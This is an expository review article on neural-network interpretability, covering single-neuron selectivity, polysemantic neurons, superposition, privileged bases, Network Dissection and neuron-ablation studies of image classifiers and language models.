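# Single-neuron selectivity, polysemantic neurons and superposition in neural networks

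## Neurons, directions and two claims about opacity

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules that the layers apply, by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are right. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards what the weights compute. One of their longest-running disputes is about the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, which many papers call units. They disagree about whether a single neuron in a trained network stands for something a person could name, and whether the neurons that seem to do so matter to how well the network works.

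The practice of studying single neurons came from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular places in the field of view, and for decades afterwards neuroscientists looked for the stimulus that drives each cell hardest. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) recount in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that machine-learning researchers later did the same with artificial neurons. By then neuroscientists had begun to doubt the method, because cells with one clear preference had turned out to be fairly uncommon, and cells with mixed preferences often carried much of the information an animal needs for its task, especially when researchers analysed them as a population.

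### A layer as a list of numbers

Each layer responds to an input with a list of numbers. Suppose a layer has three neurons and a photograph produces the list (2, 0, 1). A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number in that position, so the first neuron's activation is 2 and the second's is 0. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of positions. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, a neuron applies the same small pattern of weights across the picture, producing a grid of values called a feature map. Researchers usually count the entire map as one neuron.

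Three numbers also fix a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron, and activity in that space can be measured along directions other than the axes. The reading along a direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. With the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the photograph above gets the reading 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A photograph that produced (0, 5, 0) would get a reading of 0, because its only active neuron has a weight of 0. The first neuron by itself is the direction with weights (1, 0, 0). *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "single direction" for both individual neurons and weighted sums of several neurons.

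A network can represent something without dedicating a neuron to it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a wheel". The wheel feature might correspond to one neuron, or it might correspond to the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), in which case examining the three neurons one at a time would not reveal a wheel detector. The best-known examples come from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) interpret this as a sign that gender and royalty each have a direction. On their account, several features can be present at once, and the layer's list of activations is then the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by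 the strength of its feature.

### Why the neuron axes can be special

A three-neuron layer has infinitely many directions, but the three neurons get special attention because many layers apply an elementwise nonlinearity after mixing their inputs. This function acts on each neuron's value separately. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

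A layer without such a step passes a list *x* to the next layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. If we multiply the list by any invertible matrix *M*, such as a rotation, and change the next layer's weights to *WM*⁻¹, the next layer computes *WM*⁻¹*Mx*, which is still *Wx*. The network's outputs stay the same, but each position in the list now holds a different mixture of the original values. There is therefore no point in asking what the second position, for example, "means" in such a layer.

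A ReLU breaks this argument. Suppose the three neurons have the values (1, −1, 0) before the ReLU, which then gives (1, 0, 0). If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees beforehand, the same point has the coordinates (0, −1.41, 0). The ReLU sets the −1.41 to zero, and rotating back gives (0, 0, 0). This differs from the original output, and changing later weights can't correct it in general because the information is lost. Exact compensation is possible only for reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive amounts. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out the neuron axes and encourages features to line up with them.

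In transformers, the design behind current language models, the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that contain the neurons) have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinearity. The residual stream, a running total that every block reads from and adds to, has no privileged basis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. It therefore makes sense to look for meaningful neurons in an MLP layer, but little sense to look for them in the residual stream.

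In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, although the rotation argument gives no reason for any coordinate to stand out. Some coordinates still reached extreme values when they trained a version whose normalisation step ignores the choice of axes. Rotating that model's stream at random barely affected its performance, so the finished network did not depend on those axes. They ruled out normalisation as the cause, found rounding error unlikely, and suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong states a stronger conclusion in its title, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Training can therefore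 make some axes special, as can a network's design.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that individual neurons are interpretable. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues describe it as a minimal condition for it to make sense to ask whether features align with neurons, and they found that features often don't align even when a layer has such a basis. They propose that this is due to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

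### Meaning, need, and the need to learn

When a neuron is reported to respond to wheels, for example, readers have tended to treat three questions as one: whether the neuron has one meaning, whether the network needs that neuron, and whether the network would have worked as well if it had never learned neurons of that kind.

Researchers usually infer what a neuron means from the photographs that activate it most, or from an artificial image optimised to activate it. Either can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. The optimised image for such a neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates it. A neuron may also have several unrelated triggers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in the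 image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one with a single kind of trigger monosemantic.

To find out whether a network needs a neuron, researchers use ablation. They fix the neuron's activation at a constant for every input, run the test set again, and measure how much accuracy falls. This is hard to do to one cell in a living brain, but in an artificial network researchers can silence any neuron and record the effect on all the others. They can set the activation to zero, which seems the natural "off" value, or to the neuron's average. The argument for the average is that if a neuron's average activation is well above zero, setting it to zero may send an unusual signal to later layers. Morcos and colleagues tried both, found to their surprise that using the average lowered accuracy more,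 and used zero from then on.

Ablation works on directions too. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes rotating the axes so that the chosen direction becomes one of the coordinates, then setting that coordinate to zero. For a direction *d* of length one, this replaces the list *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*. In the earlier example, the list (2, 0, 1) has a reading of 2 along (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the ablation subtracts (1.2, 0, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6). The reading is now zero, but the third neuron is at −0.6, a value that no ReLU neuron can produce. An ablation off the neuron axes can put a layer into states that never occurred in training, and anyone comparing neurons with other directions has to account for that.

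Ablating a neuron can be harmless even when the information it carries is useful. If ten neurons all respond to wheels, deleting one may not hurt performance, because nine remain. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They add that ablation shows whether a network trained with a neuron can work without it, but not whether the network could have learned to work without ever developing that neuron. To learn whether a network has to develop a certain kind of neuron, one must train networks that are discouraged from developing it, which Leavitt and Morcos did by adding a penalty to the training objective.

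Any combination of answers is possible. The ten wheel neurons have a clear meaning, but no single one of them is necessary. A polysemantic neuron may be necessary to the network. A network may also depend heavily on a kind of neuron that a differently trained network of the same size works without.

The word "meaning" is also ambiguous. Much of the quantitative work measures class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class than to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classes are the labels the network has to assign, such as "cat" or "truck". An edge detector would score close to zero, since edges appear in pictures of everything. A wheel detector responds to cars, trucks and bicycles, with no single class standing out. Yet both are as easy to interpret as a neuron could be. Leavitt and Morcos treat class selectivity and selectivity for edge orientation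 as two types of feature selectivity, the second far less abstract. Morcos and colleagues allow that their results on classes might extend to features in general, since a class is a highly abstract feature, but they state that they did not examine feature selectivity. Even if class-selective neurons prove unimportant, neurons for edges, curves or wheels may still matter, though people have often inferred otherwise.

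### What "opaque" might mean

The general view that neural networks are opaque is older than any of these experiments, and it is usually stated quite loosely. Barrett and colleagues gave a careful version in 2018. They wrote that researchers have full access to every connection and activation in a network, yet a full understanding of how networks solve complex tasks "remains elusive". One reason they gave was size, with 60 million parameters in the image classifier AlexNet alone. Two years later, Olah and colleagues treated the "typical picture of neural networks as a black box" as familiar to every reader.

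This view contains two claims, and evidence can bear on one without touching the other:

- Individual neurons do not give a readable account of the network.
- No other set of units does either.

Both claims depend on the word "account". A readable account is built from units that a person can name, and it must be faithful, meaning that it reproduces what the network does. The first claim can therefore be true even if many neurons are readable. According to Olah and colleagues, researchers broadly agreed in 2020 that edge detectors exist, and significant scepticism began with neurons for things like ears, cars and faces. They also explain that even a minority of mixed neurons makes a network hard to describe, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible links that nobody can consider separately. The claim may well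 hold for one kind of network and fail for another. Elhage and colleagues report many clean neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, while such neurons seem rare in large language models.

Most critics of single-neuron analysis asserted only the first claim. The idea behind it goes back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky argued that a network's concepts need not coincide with its individual neurons. Leavitt and Morcos, among the sharpest critics of the neuron-by-neuron approach, concluded that researchers should study representations spread across many neurons and build tools to make them easier to understand. This advice suggests that they did not rule out readable units. They also sketched an experiment to test whether a network relies more on individual neurons or on distributed representations. Researchers would find the neurons most selective for a feature,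 such as curves, and the best direction for the same feature that doesn't align with a single neuron. They would then ablate each and compare the drop in accuracy on images that contain the feature. If ablating the direction reduces accuracy more, the network relies more on the distributed representation.

The second claim is much harder to establish because it covers every possible way of dividing up a network. Failed attempts make it more plausible but cannot prove it, and one success would refute it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the candidates. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information between words, are also polysemantic. Whole layers are too coarse. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions in data, can never return more directions than the layer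 has neurons, so it is no use if the features outnumber the neurons. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that look for a much larger set of directions, do not have that limit, but a model performs noticeably worse when their reconstructions replace its real activations. The paper treats the right way to divide a network as an unsolved problem, so the second claim is neither proved nor refuted.

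The first claim can also be disputed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues accept that concepts need not align with neurons, but report that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Researchers had adopted those latents as candidate features largely because neurons looked unreadable.

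## Concept detectors and neurons with several meanings, 2012 to 2017

The disagreement about single neurons is older than deep learning. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" of five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. One is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can with the fewest active neurons. Another is that perceiving something amounts to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each matched to a pattern about as complex as what a word stands for. Anyone with a list of the neurons' meanings could read off what such a network was representing.

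Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this kind of scheme, with one unit for each entity, a local representation. They argued instead for distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities. One attraction is that learning about one entity generalizes to similar ones. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections leaving the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. A local representation would need some extra mechanism to do this. Hinton and colleagues described each active unit in a distributed representation as representing a "microfeature" of an item, so even a supporter of the approach could expect some neurons to be readable,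 though they would not stand for whole objects.

They also admitted that it is hard to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time over the same units. Suppose four words have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding the first two gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding the last two, so a later layer can't distinguish the two pairs. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. Hinton and colleagues proposed using a separate group of units for each role, such as the one who likes and the thing liked. In the superposition of the 2022 theory, by contrast, features overlap but the network can still recover them.

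Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that selective neurons are another way to avoid ambiguity when a network represents several items at once. They trained a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, to hold several words at once, and it developed highly selective units. The University of Bristol illustrated the idea with the names RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can all be active without ambiguity if each has its own unit. This gives a reason to expect selective neurons where a layer has to keep several things distinct, and less reason to expect them elsewhere.

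Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that training examples specify only a network's inputs and outputs, not the values of the hidden units in between. Researchers therefore had to examine trained networks to learn what those units responded to. In 2012 a Google team reported a neuron for cat faces in a network trained on unlabelled YouTube frames. In 2017 OpenAI researchers reported a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, in a network trained only to predict the next character. But one neuron selected from thousands is weak evidence about the typical neuron, and neither discovery showed that individual neurons were a better place to look for concepts than any other direction in the layer.

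### The random-direction test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that last assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers usually interpreted neuron *i* by searching a set of images for those with the largest ⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩. Here φ(*x*) is the layer's list of activations for image *x*, and *e*ᵢ is the direction with a weight of 1 on neuron *i* and 0 on the rest. Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search with a random direction *v* in place of *e*ᵢ, using images that were not in the training set.

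Szegedy and colleagues first compared single neurons with random directions in a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The top images for one neuron shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, the top images for random directions also seemed to belong together. They concluded that single neurons in the higher layers are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them, and that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning. If they were right, finding a readable neuron would not be a discovery, because almost any direction would look just as readable.

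The evidence for this broad conclusion was thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score. They described one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", but a viewer who can join two descriptions with "or" can usually find one that fits. They also cited word embeddings, where rotating all the vectors preserves the relations between words, so individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. That argument applies poorly to AlexNet, because its ReLUs give its layers a privileged basis. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the top images show how a layer behaves on a particular subset of inputs and don't explain its behaviour on the rest.

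### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

Four years later, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a quantitative test. It assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they record where an object such as a wheel is in an image, as well as whether it is present.

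Their method tests every neuron as a detector for every concept. It first finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. It then marks the areas of each image where the neuron exceeds that level and compares them with the areas labelled with the concept, such as "wheel". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one, with both counts totalled over the data set. If the neuron's areas cover 1,000 pixels, the wheels cover 2,000, and 400 pixels are in both, the IoU is 400 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 400), or about 0.15. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04, and scored a layer by the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

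A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a neuron's areas and a concept's areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. The best detectors scored far higher, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports neurons for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25. Changing the threshold did not change the ranking of networks. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet. People had found 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer interpretable. For those neurons, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had too few low-level concepts to describe what those neurons respond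 to.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether readable concepts appear along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, or are rare and have been aligned with the neurons by training. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix *Q*, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all 256 neurons. When they scored these coordinates in the same way, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. Partial rotations caused a smaller loss, which grew as they rotated the axes further.

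The rotation costs no accuracy, even in a network with ReLUs, because the next layer can reverse it before any ReLU acts on the rotated values. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the scrambled coordinates. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, reset the top three layers and trained those again. Accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and on one trained on ImageNet, and both lost detectors. (Researchers who deleted neurons later used rotation as a control.)

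Two networks can be equally accurate even if one has a fifth as many concept detectors as the other. How well training lines concepts up with neurons depends on details that barely affect accuracy. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed near 50%. They suspected that it lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced many more detectors at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on single objects, which Bau and colleagues attributed to scenes containing several objects. Bowers's argument would also lead us to expect this, although the comparison was not designed to test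 it.

### Why the two tests disagree

The choice of network explains little of the disagreement, since both groups studied AlexNet and the rotation also removed detectors from the version trained on ImageNet. The choice of layer may explain some of it, because Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the "last feature layer", which may come later in AlexNet than the convolutional layer that Bau and colleagues rotated.

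The more important difference is how much of a direction's behaviour each test covers. Szegedy and colleagues looked at only a handful of images with the highest activations. Network Dissection uses every location in the top 0.5%, and it also lowers a direction's score for each instance of the concept that it misses. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the two measures disagree. After the rotation, the top images for one mixture of neurons consistently showed heads, so by eye it looked like a good head detector. Over the whole data set, however, it overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did. Similar pictures produce similar activations, so if one picture has an exceptionally high reading along a random direction, pictures like it probably do too. This would explain why the top images along such a direction resemble one another.

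The tests also differ in what counts as a meaning. A person looking at ten pictures can make up any description that fits them, while Network Dissection accepts only concepts on its list. The fixed list is stricter, but it misses any neuron or mixture that responds reliably to something recognisable for which Broden has no label. The 80% figure therefore measures the loss of detectors for Broden's concepts, and the loss of detectors for everything a person might recognise could be smaller. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah and others in the online journal Distill, reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did, which fits both results.

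Szegedy and colleagues were right that the information is in the activation space as a whole, in the sense that any rotation of the space preserves it. But at least in this layer of AlexNet, individual neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, contrary to their claim. A random mixture of 256 neurons is a weak baseline, so this result doesn't show that neurons are the most interpretable directions.

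### Several views or several meanings

Network Dissection kept only the best-scoring label for each neuron, so it was poorly suited to finding neurons with more than one meaning. Bau and colleagues mention two such neurons in the image classifier GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. One responded to horses and dogs, and the other to white ellipsoids and jets. Neuroscientists were already discussing neurons with several meanings in the 1960s, according to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

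Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to show separately several of the things that activate a neuron. The standard technique starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. This usually produces one picture, however many things activate the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues collected real images that activate the neuron, sorted them into ten clusters by how the network represents them, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. They then started from each of these averages instead of a random image.

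The results for the output neurons are easy to interpret. The pictures for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. They look nothing alike, but we know they show one concept because training assigned that concept to the neuron. A classifier has to group them together to give the right label. Variety among the images that activate a neuron is therefore not in itself evidence that the neuron has several meanings.

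Nguyen and colleagues tried to work out what an unlabelled hidden neuron in the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers detected. The image optimised to activate it looked like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. The images that activated it most also included sharks and whales, so they suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron. But it also responded to bells, human faces and trucks, and the optimisation produced something like a turtle with goggles whatever picture it started from. The neuron might be part of a distributed code and so respond to unrelated things, it might stand for an abstract concept, or it might simply detect a rounded outline resembling goggles, which would cover divers' masks, bells and truck wheels. They tried two methods for tracing which pixels had caused the response, but the maps were too noisy or ambiguous to settle which explanation was right.

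The main difficulty in telling whether a neuron has several meanings or responds to several views of one thing is that the shared property may be visual and have no name. Objects that seem unrelated to a person can therefore activate a neuron for the same reason. Researchers can guess the property and then look for images that have it but contain none of the usual objects. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, an optimised image for one neuron in GoogLeNet seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way, so the researchers revised their guess to fur texture. The real photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

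The same technique showed that another neuron responded to many kinds of ball, which are again versions of one idea. A third neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers found no idea common to all three and counted the neuron among those that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". They took such cases to suggest that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". They also acknowledged that the technique can exaggerate variety, because pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details.

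### Concepts that need several neurons

Examples like these can't show how common mixed neurons are. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how neurons and concepts overlap, using Broden and mainly AlexNet. (They call the neurons filters.) For each concept, they found the single neuron whose areas best matched the concept's, much as Network Dissection does. They then learned a weight for every neuron in the layer so that the weighted sum would mark the concept's areas as accurately as possible, and compared this sum with the single neuron on images they had not used for fitting.

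The weighted combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. When the task was only to decide whether a picture contained the concept, the share was between 85% and 90% in every layer. Some advantage is expected, because a single neuron is a combination with one nonzero weight, but that doesn't determine the size of the gain, which was as much as fourfold for some colours. Where the combination did worse, the concept usually had few training examples or covered a tiny area, so the extra weights probably fitted noise.

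Most concepts did not require the whole layer. When Fong and Vedaldi retrained the weights using only the most heavily weighted of the fifth layer's 256 neurons, accuracy at marking areas peaked at 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Parts and objects were thus marked best by several neurons together, but by far fewer than the full layer. From the third layer on, for about 80% of concepts, the neurons that matched a concept well by themselves also tended to get larger weights in its combination. A neuron that Network Dissection labels "dog" may therefore be part of how the layer represents dogs without being all of it.

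The weights for a concept also form a direction, and Fong and Vedaldi compared these directions as others had compared word embeddings. The nearest direction to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means identical directions). Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gave a direction closest to "sky", although the match was loose, with a similarity of 0.17. These results show that information about the concepts can be extracted from AlexNet, but not that its own later layers extract it in the same way.

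Fong and Vedaldi also applied the criticism of top images to single neurons, which, like random directions, look more selective in their top images than they are. For many pictures that contain a dog, the best dog neuron scored an IoU of zero, often because it never rose above its threshold anywhere in the picture. In examples from across the whole range of scores, combinations of neurons still marked dogs sensibly in most of the weaker cases, while single neurons did so only near the top.

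Their evidence that neurons serve several concepts is harder to interpret. In the first layer, about 15% of neurons were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. But that layer had only about one neuron for every eleven concepts, so some sharing was inevitable. Counting the concepts a neuron matches can also overstate how many meanings it has. Neuron 66 in the fifth layer was among the best for sheep, horses and cows, which are three concepts in Broden, but it picked out the animal's torso in all three cases and so may have only one meaning. Network Dissection would have given this neuron one label and missed the other two animals.

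## Deleting neurons to see whether selective ones matter, 2018 to 2019

Network Dissection showed that AlexNet's neurons line up with nameable concepts better than random directions do. But a neuron can line up with a concept without contributing to the network's answers, and researchers have to remove it to find out whether it contributes. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind removed neurons from three image classifiers and concluded that the neurons most selective for one class were no more important than the others. Within months, a group that included three of the Network Dissection researchers ran a similar experiment, measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

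### Selectivity and damage in three networks

The DeepMind team used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer residual network, a deep convolutional design, trained on ImageNet. For each neuron they calculated the average activation on the test images of each class. Their class selectivity index is

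(μ_max − μ_others) / (μ_max + μ_others)

where μ_max is the neuron's average for the class that excites it most and μ_others is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on trucks and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that only trucks activate scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron gets a low score if it carries a little information about every class. They therefore repeated the comparisons with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation narrows down the class, regardless of which classes it helps to tell apart. The results were similar.

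They then deleted the neurons one at a time, by setting each to zero, and recorded how much worse the network did on the test images. If selective neurons were especially important, ranking the neurons by selectivity should give a similar order to ranking them by damage. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On MNIST it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, deleting highly selective neurons also did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

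When the team calculated the correlation separately for each layer, they found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative result on CIFAR-10. In later layers selectivity and importance were simply unrelated. They also found that deletions in early layers did more damage than deletions in later ones, and that selectivity rises with depth in the two convolutional networks. (Both facts turn out to matter for how one reads the −0.428.)

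Some neurons are still more important than others, and their importance can be predicted. Researchers who shrink networks by removing neurons already knew that the summed size of a neuron's incoming weights is a good predictor. As a check, Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with this measure and found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10.

In their other main experiment, they deleted neurons cumulatively, in random order, until accuracy fell to chance. They had trained some of the networks on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled, so that a network could classify those images correctly only by memorising them. These networks lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on unshuffled labels. They suggested that memorising takes more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, so a random deletion is more likely to remove a neuron the network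 needs. Adding random noise to all the neurons at once gave the same result, so the fragility was not limited to the directions of individual neurons.

The link between generalization and robustness to neuron deletion also appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across 96 combinations of training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

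Networks trained with batch normalisation withstood the deletion of neurons better, and their neurons were much less class-selective, though each neuron carried more information about the classes in total. Because batch normalisation usually improves networks, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons "may actually be *harmful*" to performance. This was a guess from a correlation, since batch normalisation also changes a good deal else about training, and any of those changes could explain the improvement.

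They also wrote that methods which analyse highly selective neurons, or search for the image that best activates a neuron, "may be misleading", but cautioned that "we have not measured feature selectivity". Morcos and Barrett (2018) did not include this caveat in DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing neurons", and treated "selective" and "interpretable" as the same thing. By that standard, a wheel detector would count as confusing because it responds to several classes.

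### Damage that the average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Bolei Zhou and three co-authors accepted the finding about overall accuracy and examined how removing units affects individual classes. They studied AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, each trained separately on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, so it hardly matters by DeepMind's measure. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" scenes and by 15 on "bedroom" scenes.

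Both sets of numbers are right, because deleting a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. The test set has 200 photographs of each class, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23 / 365, or about 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about 0.10 points, roughly half of the total drop, and the rest is the net result of gains and losses in the other 363 classes. Even if deleting a neuron took one class from perfect accuracy to zero, that loss would lower overall accuracy by only 100 / 365, or 0.27 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would lower it by 0.1 points.

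Other neurons besides the bed neuron also mattered for particular classes. Deleting a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, a neuron for signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single deletion in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

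Zhou's team also deleted neurons in sequence, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Averaged over all classes, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the targeted class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made a negligible difference. Because the procedure selects the neurons whose removal does the most damage, it shows how few deletions can severely reduce accuracy on a class. The random deletions better indicate what an ordinary group of neurons contributes.

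Reporting the worst-hit class carries a similar risk. If we delete anything and then look for the largest of 365 class losses, we will probably find a fairly large one by chance. As a control, the team deleted random directions, using the rotation from Network Dissection. These deletions also hurt particular classes, but the largest losses were smaller than for neurons, even though deleting directions off the neuron axes can push a layer into states it doesn't normally reach. Deleting neurons also reduced overall accuracy more than deleting random directions, but the gap was so small that the team had to magnify the plot's scale to make it visible.

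So neurons matter to particular classes more than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. The evidence that the *selective* neurons are the ones that matter is weaker. In the scene-trained AlexNet, deleting a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in its worst-hit class, but a smaller loss overall. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original DeepMind paper, accepted this result but called the correlation relatively weak, at about −0.22. (It is negative because they count a loss of accuracy as a negative change.) They wrote that some highly selective neurons were critical to a class and many were unimportant.

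Zhou's team also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a neuron was deleted. They trained a simple classifier on the neurons of three networks and tested it on those of two others. It picked the correct class 38.1% of the time when given a neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and 38.7% when given the neuron's overlap with each of Network Dissection's concepts. Although the classifier was wrong more than 60% of the time, it did far better than chance, which suggests that a label such as "bed" carries some information about what the neuron does for the network.

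The two teams agree about batch normalisation. Zhou's team found that it reduces the losses in the worst-hit classes, as one would expect if it spreads class information more widely. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a stronger effect. When Zhou's team applied it to the last convolutional layer, the worst-class losses there shrank greatly and the layer had far fewer concept detectors, while overall accuracy fell by two points. Deleting neurons in the layer below then caused larger losses. How much a network relies on specialised neurons therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

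### Spare copies and mixed layers

The averaging argument works well for ImageNet but poorly for the other two networks in the DeepMind study, which were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those datasets have ten classes each, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to see. The negative correlation came from CIFAR-10, so if selective neurons matter in that network, something other than averaging must be hiding their importance.

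One candidate is redundancy, as with the ten wheel neurons that can substitute for one another. Dropout can produce redundancy. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a memorising network can become robust to dropout by copying information to a few extra neurons, and that training does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires. Their memorising networks withstood deletion up to about the fraction of neurons dropped in training, and then deteriorated quickly.

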